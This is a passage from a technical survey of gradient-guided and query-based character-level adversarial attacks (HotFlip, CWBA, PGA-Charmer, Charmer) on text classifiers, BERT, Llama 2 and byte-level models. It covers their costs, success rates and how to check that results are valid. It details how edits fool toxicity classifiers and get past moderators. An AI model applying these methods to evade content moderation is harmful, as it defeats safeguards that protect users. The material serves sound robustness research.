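However, the random attacker made very few attempts. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou report 8,900 queries for the random attack on French. The test set had about 1,100 sentences, so if this number is a total, as its size suggests, it made about eight queries per sentence. An attacker that tried a few hundred edits per sentence and kept the best would be a much stronger baseline.

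The targeted attack is harder still, because it has to replace the chosen word with a specific other word. In one German example, the misspelling "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation. With a beam width of five, the gradient attack again did significantly better than random edits, though both succeeded much less often than in the controlled attack. The target in these tests was the translation model's second most likely word. When it was the hundredth most likely, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

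The translation and classification results suggest that the gradient's advantage over random edits grows as successful edits become rarer. This would explain why random edits could compete with gradient-based edits at causing general damage to a translation but almost never fooled the news classifier.

### Toxic comments and a faster imitation

Gil and colleagues measured the number of edits and the running time of attacks on a character-level classifier of toxic comments, a recurrent network with attention trained on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. The attacks used only flips and continued until the model no longer rated a comment as toxic, so they reported the number of flips instead of the success rate within a fixed budget.

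The last column below is calculated from the paper's relative speeds and its one absolute time, 12 milliseconds per flip for the imitating network on an Nvidia GTX 1080Ti. The paper reports no times for random flips.

| Attack | Mean flips, all comments | Mean flips, easier 85% | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | – |
| HotFlip, beam width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
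| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |
| Imitating network | 5.05 | 1.88 | 0.06 |

Random flips needed 12 times as many edits as HotFlip with a beam width of ten. An attack that always edited the character with the most attention, and chose the new character at random, needed even more edits than random flips, 70.6 on average.

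The averages over all comments overstate how much a wide beam helps on most of them. On 85% of the comments, a width of one needed almost exactly as many flips as a width of ten. The remaining 15% mostly repeated the same profanities many times, so the attack had to change many words. The two averages imply that a width of one took about 80 flips on these comments and a width of ten about 18. Doubling the width from five to ten doubled the running time but saved only a tenth of a flip on average. HotFlip+, which checks its shortlist with forward passes, saved more than one flip per comment but took nearly three times as long as the beam of ten.

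Gil and colleagues replaced the search with a network trained to imitate it. They ran HotFlip+ on 13,815 toxic comments and trained the network to predict each flip HotFlip+ had chosen, first the position and then the new character. Given a comment, the network returns a flip in a single pass, without using the target's gradients. It was 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of five and 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of ten. On the easier comments it needed slightly fewer flips than either, probably because it was trained on the output of HotFlip+, which is a better search. Some of its edits also fooled a commercial toxicity classifier whose parameters were secret.

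The speed-up doesn't account for the time needed to make the training examples. At 6.5 seconds per comment, attacking 13,815 comments with HotFlip+ takes about 25 hours on the same GPU. The actual time must be longer, because the attacks used to make training examples continued until the toxicity score was well below 0.5. The network saves 2.3 seconds per comment compared with a beam of ten, so it takes about 40,000 comments to make up those 25 hours. Training the network may be worthwhile for someone who needs attacked examples continually, but not for a single robustness test on a few thousand texts.

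Yang and colleagues' Gumbel Attack also trades success rate for speed. It trains a network to choose both the positions and the replacement characters. It succeeded less often than Greedy Attack but was the fastest method in their comparison, even when its training time was included and spread over the test set.

### Comparing costs fairly

Comparing how much computation attacks use means little unless they face the same model, texts, allowed edits and stopping rule. Even then, an attack that gives up early will appear to use little computation. The totals should therefore include failed attempts and be reported with the success rate. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou counted queries over all attempts but edits only over the successful ones. Both choices are reasonable, but dividing the query count by the edit count would not give the queries per edit. The most useful result is a curve of the success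 rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes per text, because one attack may succeed more often with few passes and another with many.

The right measure of an attack's speed depends on who runs it. For an outsider using a commercial service, it is the number of queries, which doesn't include gradient computations on a substitute model. For the model's owner, it is the amount of computation, with forward and backward passes counted separately. If a paper reports only the "queries" of a gradient attack, it may leave out half of the passes.

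In training, a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because training needs derivatives for the parameters as well as for each layer's inputs. An attack needs only the derivatives that lead back to the text. Switching off the parameter gradients can bring the computation for a backward pass close to that of a forward pass, so a tester who converts backward passes into forward passes should measure the ratio on the actual model.

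Running times are comparable only on the same hardware, so the times from Gil and colleagues, who used a GTX 1080Ti, can't be compared with those from Yang and colleagues, who used a Tesla K80. Batching can affect running time even more than the choice of GPU, and a query-based attack looks slow if its implementation submits one text at a time. Each attack should run at the batch size that suits it best, and the report should give both the time for one text and the time for the whole test set.

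The measured time should also include work outside the model, such as sorting the scores and checking whether an edit produces a real word. If an attack depends on a trained network or a substitute model, the comparison should also include the time spent training it and the number of texts the tester divided that time across.

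## When a tokenizer stands between characters and model

HotFlip needs a derivative for each character's entry in a one-hot table, but BERT and Llama have no character table. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector per token. An attacker can still compute a gradient, but only with respect to the token vectors.

### What one typo does to the tokens

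Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, give the example of "boston", which is a single token. Changing one letter gives "bosfon", which they say becomes three tokens, bo, ##sf and ##on. (In BERT's vocabulary, ## marks a piece that continues a word.)

The exact pieces of "bosfon" are doubtful. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining letters. In another of the paper's examples, the pieces "bo", "sl" and "on" are joined, and the tokenizer then splits the result into "bos" and "lon". If the same vocabulary contains "bos", "bosfon" should also start with that piece. In either case, changing one letter replaces a familiar token with several unrelated ones.

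Abad Rocamora and colleagues write such a model as

f(S) = f̂(G(S) · T)

where S is the text, G the tokenizer, T the matrix of token vectors and f̂ the rest of the network. A backward pass goes through f̂ and T but stops at G. A character-level model gives an output even for a row that is 98% d and 2% P, but a tokenizer compares strings with a list, and there is no string that is 98% "mood" and 2% "mooP". The flip derivative is therefore undefined, which is not the same as zero.

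The edit can also change the number of tokens. If "boston" becomes three tokens, every later token in the text moves two places to the right.

The token gradient can score one kind of typo, the kind that replaces one token with exactly one other. If "mood" and "moon" are both in the vocabulary, the estimated gain from changing "mood" to "moon" is (E(moon) − E(mood)) · h, as in HotFlip. But when the whole word is one token, such an edit usually produces another real word, which Ebrahimi and colleagues don't allow.

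The HotFlip attack in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) replaces whole tokens, so its edits don't look like typos. It picks the five positions with the largest gradients and substitutes the vocabulary items whose vectors have the largest dot product with the gradient. An attack counts as successful if it raises the loss by more than 10%, so the paper's success rates aren't comparable with rates based on how many texts are misclassified.

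*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much noise changes the token sequence for five tokenizers, including those of BERT-style models and Llama. At a noise level of 0.1, character noise changed the sequence by 66% to 86% of its length, while word noise changed it by 9% to 11%. The paper concludes that a character edit changes the token sequence several times as much as a word edit does.

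That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a single typo. If the noise level is the share of characters or words altered, changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), while changing 10% of words damages 10%. Assuming one token per word, a typo then causes about two token edits per damaged word, and a word replacement causes about one.

### CWBA: replacing pieces of words

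Liu and colleagues' attack, CWBA, works on tokens but chooses them so that the result looks like a misspelling. It cuts a word into at least three pieces, keeps the first and last, and uses gradients to find a new middle. For example, it cuts "dallas" into da, ##ll and ##as, and replacing ##ll with ##11 gives "da11as".

```
CWBA(text)
  rank the words by the average gradient length at their tokens
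  for k = 2 to 15
    cut each of the top k words into a start, a middle and an end
    repeat 300 times
      mix the vectors of the possible middle pieces
      run the model on the mixture and compute the loss
      adjust the mixing weights along the gradient
    if the mixture doesn't fool the model, go on to the next k
    draw a text from the weights, and stop if the model errs on it
```

For each middle piece, the attack keeps a score φ(j) for every candidate j in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into weights and feeds the model the weighted average of the candidates' vectors:

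weight(j) = exp((φ(j) + noise(j)) / T) / Σ exp((φ(v) + noise(v)) / T)

Here T is a temperature, set to 1, and the sum runs over all candidates v. The average changes smoothly with φ, so the gradient reaches the scores. This is the Gumbel-softmax trick, although according to the paper the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 rather than from a Gumbel distribution.

A mixture can fool the model even when no single piece in it would. CWBA therefore adds a second loss term, computed with only the highest-weighted piece at each position. Each term reaches zero only when a wrong category's score exceeds the correct one's by 7. This wide margin probably helps the attack still work after the mixture is converted to text.

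Two penalties keep the edits small. One discourages changes in the length of a piece, and the other discourages replacing a piece with one that looks different. To measure visual similarity, Liu and colleagues rendered every piece in Helvetica and ran the images through an image-recognition network. On AG's News, removing both penalties raised the mean edit distance from 17.3 to 37.8 but lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack only from 3.2% to 2.4%.

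The choice of words matters far more. When the attack chose words at random, the remaining accuracy was 54.2%. So the gradient is very useful for finding the important words, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps in choosing the new pieces, because every variant used the gradient to choose them.

One test in the published algorithm appears to be reversed, so an implementer should check it. The algorithm treats the attack as failed, and goes on to more words, if the loss is below the margin of 7, but the loss falls as the attack gets closer to success.

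Another problem is that the tokenizer splits CWBA's altered text again before the model receives it, and may not recover the pieces CWBA chose. Liu and colleagues found that 31.2% of the altered words were split into different pieces, but that this caused only 3% of attacks to fail. To make these mismatches less common, CWBA keeps the first and last pieces as long as possible, since long pieces are less likely to merge with their neighbours. The attack also can't produce a misspelling if the vocabulary lacks the required middle piece.

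CWBA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 3.2%, a success rate of 96.6%. DeepWordBug reduced it to 23.7%, a success rate of 75%. On the same dataset, CWBA had success rates between 92% and 97% against RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, which also use subword tokenizers.

Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.1 queries per text for CWBA and 319 for DeepWordBug, but these numbers can't include every forward and backward pass. CWBA takes up to 300 gradient steps for a single value of k. If a query means one value of k, 6.1 queries are up to about 1,800 steps, each with two forward and two backward passes because there are two loss terms. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

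### PGA-Charmer: mixing whole edited texts

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested PGA-Charmer, a version of their query-based attack Charmer that uses projected gradient ascent (PGA). Like Charmer, it first selects promising positions. It then makes every candidate edit at those positions, tokenizes each edited text separately and mixes the results. Because tokenization comes before mixing, the gradient never has to pass through the tokenizer.

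Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the tables of token vectors for the candidates, padded with zeros to the same length. The attack gives candidate i a weight uᵢ and runs the model on

u₁E₁ + u₂E₂ + …

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. It repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, and after each move it restores the two conditions by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative results to zero. For example, if a move leaves three weights at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting 0.2 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. At the end, the attack keeps the candidate with the largest weight.

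The derivative of the loss with respect to uᵢ is Eᵢ · h, where h is the gradient at the mixed table and the product runs over all its entries. If all the weight starts on the original text E₀, candidate i's advantage over it is

(Eᵢ − E₀) · h

This is the HotFlip score computed with token vectors instead of character vectors. One backward pass is enough to score all the candidates, however the tokenizer splits them.

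But the score has the same weakness as HotFlip's insertion score. If a typo splits the third token of a text into three, all later tokens move two slots, and the formula adds a term for each of them even though those words haven't changed. The mixture then averages unrelated words in the same slot.

Padding is also a problem. The paper states that adding zeros doesn't change the model's output, which is true if the model ignores the padded slots. But in a mixture, the same slot may be padding for one candidate and a real token for another, and the model can't ignore it for only one of them.

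The final step keeps only the candidate with the largest weight, which may not fool the model even if the mixture did. The best mixture has at least as high a loss as the best single candidate, because putting all the weight on one candidate is also a mixture. If the final weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the text that the attack keeps made up only 40% of the mixture that fooled the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues hope that this text works but claim no guarantee.

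### Results on BERT

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared both workarounds with attacks that use only queries. They targeted a BERT classifier from the TextAttack library, trained on AG's News, and tested each attack on up to 1,000 texts using an Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Mean edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | no | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |
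| Charmer-Fast | no | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | no | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
| PGA-Charmer | partly | 86.94% | 7.33 | 8.15 |
| CWBA | yes | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 |
| DeepWordBug | no | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |

Charmer succeeded more often than either gradient attack and with far fewer edits. CWBA took 20 times as long as Charmer, probably because its steps can't run as a batch. PGA-Charmer took only 7% less time than Charmer, and Charmer-Fast beat it on all three measures.

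The time saved was larger on some of the other datasets. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative. In RTE, the model decides whether a sentence follows from a given text, and the attack edits only the sentence.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Mean edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| SST-2 | Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
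| SST-2 | PGA-Charmer | 97.52% | 2.68 | 1.09 |
| RTE | Charmer | 97.01% | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| RTE | Charmer-Fast | 89.55% | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| RTE | PGA-Charmer | 72.64% | 1.53 | 0.65 |

On RTE, PGA-Charmer took about a quarter of Charmer's time but failed on more than a quarter of the texts. The low edit distances of PGA-Charmer and Charmer-Fast on RTE are misleading. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that Charmer-Fast fails on the hard examples, which need more edits. PGA-Charmer was also faster but less successful than Charmer on two other datasets of sentence pairs. On all five datasets, Charmer-Fast succeeded more often than PGA-Charmer, with fewer edits and in less time.

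On these models, query-based search had a higher success rate than the gradient method, though the gradient method was somewhat faster than the full version of Charmer. Testing fewer positions is a better way to save time than switching to this gradient method.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed Charmer, built PGA-Charmer as an alternative to it, and ran the comparison themselves. They ran the other attacks with default settings, and the attacks didn't all have the same edit budget. Liu and colleagues' attack likewise came first in their own comparison.

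Such choices can have a very large effect. GBDA, a gradient-based attack that replaces whole tokens, succeeded against BERT on AG's News 96% of the time in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 42% of the time in Abad Rocamora and colleagues'. Its mean edit distance was 76.3 in the first and 17.8 in the second, so it probably ran under much tighter limits in the second. CWBA's success rate differed by ten percentage points between the two papers and DeepWordBug's by 15. These two differences are about as large as the gap between Charmer and PGA-Charmer on AG's News. However, CWBA needed more than four times as many edits as Charmer even by the figures of Liu and colleagues, who introduced CWBA.

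Neither paper tests a hybrid that uses (Eᵢ − E₀) · h to shortlist edits and then runs the model on each, as HotFlip+ does for a character-level model. This would avoid choosing a text by its share of a mixture. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do suggest combining the speed of gradients with the success rate of queries.

An attacker who has to use a substitute model can't count on these success rates. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues submitted Charmer's edited texts to a model other than the one they had attacked, that model misclassified at most 55% of them, and at most 10% on AG's News. One likely reason is that Charmer stops as soon as the attacked model misclassifies the text, which is often by a small margin.

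### Llama 2 as a classifier

A large language model can classify texts without extra training if the prompt contains the classification question. Abad Rocamora and colleagues asked Llama 2-Chat 7B whether each film review was positive or negative and compared the probabilities it gave the possible answers. The attack could edit only the review.

Charmer-Fast, limited to 40 positions inside the ten most important tokens, succeeded on 95.47% of the reviews, with an average of 2.55 edits and 1.47 seconds per text. DeepWordBug succeeded on 50.82% with 5.24 edits. On RTE, Charmer-Fast succeeded on 97.10% with 1.68 edits. A model with 7 billion parameters was therefore about as easy to fool with a few character edits as BERT.

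The token shortcut roughly halved the time on the film reviews and barely lowered the success rate. On a question-answering dataset, it also nearly halved the time, but the success rate fell from 96.8% to 93.5%.

Some of the paper's figures for competing attacks look like copying errors. On RTE, DeepWordBug has the same success rate, edit distance, similarity score and time for two language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. One of TextFooler's results for Llama 2 also reappears under Vicuna for a different dataset. Charmer-Fast's results show no such repetition.

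No attack in the Llama 2 comparison used gradients to choose its edits, so the comparison doesn't show whether gradients would help against Llama 2. The model dates from 2023, and these 2024 results may not hold for current models.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a gradient-guided search for character edits against a current language model used as a classifier. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks language models used as classifiers, but with texts that other language models write. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tests DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a fixed set of surface edits and no automated search. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) studies character-level attacks, but on the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

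### Models that read bytes

Some newer language models have no tokenizer and read text as bytes. An English letter is one byte, so a flip changes one row of a one-hot table with 256 columns, and HotFlip's derivative is defined again. Other characters can take several bytes, so a single character edit like replacing "e" with "€" changes one byte and inserts two. An attacker also has to avoid byte flips that produce invalid text.

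In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) describe BLT, a model that groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small network reads the bytes, and a much larger one processes the patches. At 8 billion parameters, BLT performed about as well as a Llama 3 model they trained with the same amount of computation.

The ordinary HotFlip formula would miss most of a flip's effect on BLT. At each position, the model adds the byte's own vector to vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there. A flip in the middle of a text changes the lookup for the byte itself and for the 33 strings that contain it (three of three bytes, four of four bytes, and so on up to eight). The derivative for the byte's own vector covers only one of these 34 lookups.

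The attacker can correct for this, because the new strings are known before the model runs. For a flip from a to b at position i, the first-order estimate, up to a constant factor, is

gain = (E(b) − E(a)) · h(i) + Σ (E(new string) − E(old string)) · h(j)

where the sum runs over the 33 changed strings and j is the position where each one ends. It takes no extra backward pass.

The patch boundaries are harder to handle. A separate small language model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where the uncertainty of that prediction exceeds a threshold. A typo can make the following bytes harder to predict and so move a boundary. The gradient is computed with the boundaries fixed, so it doesn't include that part of the typo's effect. A simpler version of BLT starts a new patch after each space or similar character, so changing one letter to another doesn't move any boundary.

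Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, present H-Net, which learns where to put its boundaries. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes after a few layers and computes

p = ½ (1 − cosine similarity)

The larger main network receives only vectors whose p is at least 0.5. A smoothing step lets some gradient reach p during training, but the cut at 0.5 remains. A flip that raises p from 0.49 to 0.51 adds a vector to the main network's input, and a first-order estimate can miss this change just as it missed the ReLU unit that flip A switched on.

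Published robustness tests of byte-level models use noise that doesn't depend on the model. Pagnoni and colleagues, for example, altered HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Llama 3.1 had about 16 times as much training data as the other two models in the comparison.

| Change to the text | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
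| None | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| All capitals, with spaces between | 45.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Mean of the five changes | 56.9% | 64.3% | 65.1% |

The paper gives BLT's mean as 64.3%, but BLT's five scores average 65.1%, which fits the 8-point advantage over Llama 3 stated in the text. BLT is clearly more robust than the model trained on the same data, but barely more robust than Llama 3.1, which had more training data. More data can therefore offset much of the harm a tokenizer does under this kind of noise.

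Other comparisons also found larger losses in tokenizer-based models than in models that read bytes. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports that writing prompts in capitals lowered accuracy three times as much in a tokenizer-based model as in a model that builds word vectors from bytes. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that rewriting programming problems lowered a tokenizer-based model's score from 32.9% to 14.9% and a byte-level model's from 26.2% to 18.7%. The biggest difference came from changes in spacing and indentation.

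*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) finds that an H-Net trained to imitate a tokenizer-based model is also resilient to the five changes in the table. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) finds that H-Nets resist character noise much better than Llama 3.2 models, but even its best H-Net averages only 31.6%. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte-level design averages 29.0% on clean and altered HellaSwag questions, and an ordinary Transformer averages 27.7%. Such small differences mean little, because guessing among HellaSwag's four options gives 25%.

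None of this shows how a byte-level model would hold up against edits chosen to fool it. The original HotFlip classifier withstood nearly all random changes but few of HotFlip's. Removing the tokenizer may make BLT and H-Net more robust to ordinary typos but easier to attack with gradients. No published work appears to have tested this, although Hwang and colleagues have released H-Net's code and trained weights, which are all such an attack needs.

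## Checking that a result is valid

A misclassified text counts against a classifier only if the classifier was right before the attack, the edits stay within the budget, and readers would still give the edited text its original label. A program can check the first two conditions, but it should check the budget by comparing the original and final strings, not by counting search steps.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. Gil and colleagues used their imitating network to attack Google's Perspective API, which rates a comment as toxic above a score of 0.7, non-toxic below 0.3 and uncertain in between. They report that 42% of 136 attacked comments changed label, but they counted a move from toxic to uncertain as a change. The average score fell only from 0.9 to 0.67. They also print seven examples made with another version of the network. Three of these ended below 0.3, and one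 started at 0.69, so the API hadn't rated it toxic before the attack.

### Do readers still give the same label?

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still label attacked texts correctly. They took 600 news texts that their classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each category, and attacked half of them. All 300 edited versions fooled the classifier. At least three crowd workers labelled each text, and the workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the attacked ones.

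The drop of 1.78 percentage points is small, but the study can't measure it precisely, because the two halves contain different texts. If we count one judgement per text, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the true drop could be zero or more than five. The workers also disagreed with the official label on about one clean text in eight, so some texts probably had no clear category. A stricter study would show the clean and edited versions of each text to different readers and leave out texts that readers mislabel even when clean.

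Gil and colleagues showed five annotators a total of 150 sentences, a mixture of toxic, non-toxic and attacked toxic ones. No annotator saw both the original and attacked versions of the same sentence. The annotators judged 89.8% of the toxic sentences and 87.6% of the attacked ones to be toxic. If the three groups were the same size, the difference is about one sentence in 50.

A network trained to imitate HotFlip produced the attacked sentences. It needed 8.6 flips on average, compared with 4.6 for HotFlip, so HotFlip's own edits would probably be no harder to read. But Gil and colleagues don't say how many non-toxic sentences the annotators called toxic, so a general tendency to call sentences toxic could explain part of the agreement. Hostility is also easy to recognise through typos, as in their printed examples, where "shut up" becomes "xhjt up" and "die" becomes "dke".

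Neither study tested whether readers noticed the edits, could recover the exact words, or took longer to read them. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An abusive comment with strange spelling can still hurt its target if the target can read it. But an attacker who needs to get past both the classifier and a human moderator has to avoid odd spellings.

### Legible, natural and similar

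The number of edits is a poor guide to legibility. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters with lookalikes from many scripts. They showed annotators two altered versions of a word, with the original hidden, and asked which was more legible. A simple model using only the number of changed letters and the result's distance from the original matched the researchers' own judgements 56.7% of the time. The words were shown alone, and a surrounding sentence would have helped readers.

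Readers can also find a legible typo unnatural. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), at least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in a sentence looked natural. Some typos followed the keyboard layout, and others were random edits of the same four kinds. In English, the average reader accepted 10.00 of 15 sentences with keyboard typos and 4.79 of 15 with random ones.

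HotFlip chooses edits without regard to keyboard layout, so they probably resemble random typos more than keyboard typos. The sentences had typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of their words. HotFlip averages eight edits in a 200-character text, which affects about a quarter of the words and so falls within that range. Zhao and colleagues also found that language models coped better with keyboard typos than with random ones. Restricting an attack to neighbouring keys therefore makes its edits more realistic but may lower its success rate.

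Automatic scores cost less than human ratings but can be wrong about character edits in particular. In *perturber*, a tool that alters texts for robustness tests, Tran (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether 313 altered texts kept their meaning. The model accepted every formatting change but gave character edits a low score. Tran attributes the low score to the fact that these edits deliberately distort the text, and says that a reader can still recover the meaning, but the test included no human readers. The score may also be low because the model processes text through a tokenizer and so may have the weakness the attack exploits.

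Similarity scores can also miss changes in meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review research papers, measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares word vectors. An attack that inserts punctuation, as in "c&onjunction", averaged 0.975. An attack that replaces whole words averaged 0.983, although its printed example changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". A filter based on this score could therefore reject a harmless typo and accept a word that reverses the meaning.

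### When an edit makes another word

Changing one letter turns "I would not recommend this film" into "I would now recommend this film". A sentiment classifier that switches from negative to positive is correct about the new sentence, so the edit should not count as a successful attack. HotFlip prevents such edits by prohibiting changes that produce a word in the vocabulary.

The rule can only exclude words that are on the word list. Ebrahimi and colleagues' table of edited words includes "ships" changed to "hips", so either their vocabulary lacked "hips" or they didn't apply the rule there. A non-word can also be ambiguous. In "I would noz recommend this film", the reader can't tell whether the writer meant "not" or "now". A word list also doesn't rule out edits to numbers, and changing "3%" to "8%" can change the right answer to a question. Zhao and colleagues excluded numbers from their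 typos for this reason.

In other cases, the rule is too strict. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) studies words such as "form" and "from", which become indistinguishable when a model ignores the order of the inner letters. Sperduti hypothesizes that few English words collide in this way, and that those that do appear in such different contexts that the intended word is obvious. If so, many edits that produce real words are still easy to understand. A topic label is also harder to change than a sentiment label, since a story about a port keeps its topic when one "ships" becomes "hips".

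Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attack on a sentence classifier may change the meaning of a word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. This is reasonable, but someone then has to check that the sentence does. Their attack, Charmer, has no rule against turning one dictionary word into another, so its successes on film reviews could include edits like "not" to "now". A tester who runs Charmer should have people read every successful text in which an edit created a new dictionary word.

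### HotFlip on whole words

Replacing whole words makes it much harder to preserve a text's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to a word-level network that classified film-review sentences from SST as positive or negative. They allowed a replacement only if the two words had the same part of speech and vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing common function words or swapping one form of a word for another.

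Under these rules, the attack succeeded on only 41 sentences with one or two replacements, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. Some successes are convincing. A negative review called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the network although the review remained negative. Another success changed "exudes none of the charm" to "infuses none of the charm", which is understandable but no longer good English.

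The character-level attack fooled its classifier on more than 90% of texts, but this doesn't show that word-level models are more robust. The two experiments used different networks and datasets, and the strict rules left the word-level attack few replacements to try.

Looser rules produce more successes, but many of them are invalid. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, TextGrad's developers found that 56.5% of the attacks made with their method, a gradient-based attack on whole tokens, changed the meaning of the text. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested TextGrad against BERT on film reviews, it succeeded 94% of the time. If 56.5% of those successes were invalid, the rate of valid successes would be about 41%.

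### When the gradient or the text is wrong

A gradient attack can fail because the gradient has vanished, which makes a weak model look robust. This can happen when the model is so confident that the correct category's probability rounds to 1. In the toy classifier with a single score s, the rounding occurs when s exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, but only about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic. A model that runs in low precision can therefore appear to resist an attack that would work at full precision.

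The problem is often visible in the edits. When all candidate edits have equal scores, most software returns the first one, so the edits cluster at the start of the text. Other signs are gradient tables full of zeros and a success rate no better than that of random edits. Differentiating the classifier's score instead of the loss should fix this fault.

A more general check is to run a query-based attack such as Charmer on the same texts, since it doesn't depend on the gradient. If it succeeds far more often within the same budget, the gradient attack's failures are due more to a weak attack than to a robust model. Another check is to raise the budget. Nearly every attack should succeed when the budget is large enough, so a success rate that levels off well below 100% points to a fault in the search.

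If a test ignores preprocessing, it can count attacks that would fail against the real service or miss attacks that would work. Suppose a service converts text to lower case and removes punctuation inside words before the network reads it. HotFlip's "pas!t" then becomes "past", which undoes the edit, and "mooP" becomes "moop", which is not the string the attack scored. A tester who feeds the edited one-hot table straight to the network skips these steps and will report successes that can't happen in the real service.

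A tester makes the opposite error by computing gradients without the preprocessing and then submitting the final text to the full service. The attack wastes edits on capitals and exclamation marks that the preprocessing removes. The service then looks more robust than it is, because an attacker who knew about the preprocessing would choose other letters.

The tester can detect either error by saving the edited text as an ordinary string, submitting it to the complete system and comparing the prediction with the one recorded during the attack. If the two differ for any text, the attack should exclude edits that the preprocessing removes. The same test detects edits beyond the point where the model truncates a long text, and edited text that the tokenizer splits into different tokens from those used during the attack.

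### Rates and averages that don't match

An attack's success rate depends on which texts the tester counts in the denominator. Suppose a test uses 1,000 texts, and the model misclassifies 100 of them before any attack. Of the other 900, the attack succeeds on 630, fails on 170 and runs out of time on 100.

| What the tester computes | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes among all correctly classified texts | 630 / 900 = 70% |
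| The same, leaving out unfinished attacks | 630 / 800 = 79% |
| Successes among all texts | 630 / 1,000 = 63% |
| All errors after the attack | 730 / 1,000 = 73% |

The first row matches the definition of attack success rate, with unfinished attacks counted as failures. If a paper gives the accuracy before and after the attack, a reader can check its success rate:

success rate = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

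Here that is 1 − 27/90 = 70%. The formula works only if the tester doesn't edit texts that the classifier already gets wrong. If the tester edits every text, some edits will correct existing errors and offset some of the new ones. Tran found that replacing words with easily confused ones hardly changed the average accuracy of several language models, although about fifty of each model's answers changed.

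Success rates in the same paper can also differ because the attacks allowed different edits or had different criteria for success. Ebrahimi and colleagues report a 98.16% success rate on the full test set for an attack that used only flips, where any wrong prediction counted as a success. Their rate of over 90% isn't comparable, because that attack could also insert and delete characters but had to reach 0.9 confidence in the wrong prediction.

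Average edit distance is misleading if it covers only the successes, as with Charmer-Fast on RTE. A starker case comes from QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested these two attacks on it against BERT:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | 17.70% | 1.57 |
| Charmer | 97.68% | 1.94 |

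The first attack failed on more than four-fifths of the texts, so its apparently lower number of edits is misleading. A median that counts each failure as "more than the budget" corrects for this. Charmer's median is then within its budget, while the first attack's is not. It is also fair to compare averages only on texts where both attacks succeeded, but a curve of the success rate at one, two, three and more edits is the most informative.

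### Which HotFlip?

The HotFlip versions in AllenNLP, OpenAttack and TextAttack all replace words. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists "hotflip (word swap)", and its source code describes the recipe as a reproduction of the word-level attack. The recipe changes at most two words and applies Ebrahimi and colleagues' rules for preserving meaning, except the one against swapping one form of a word for another.

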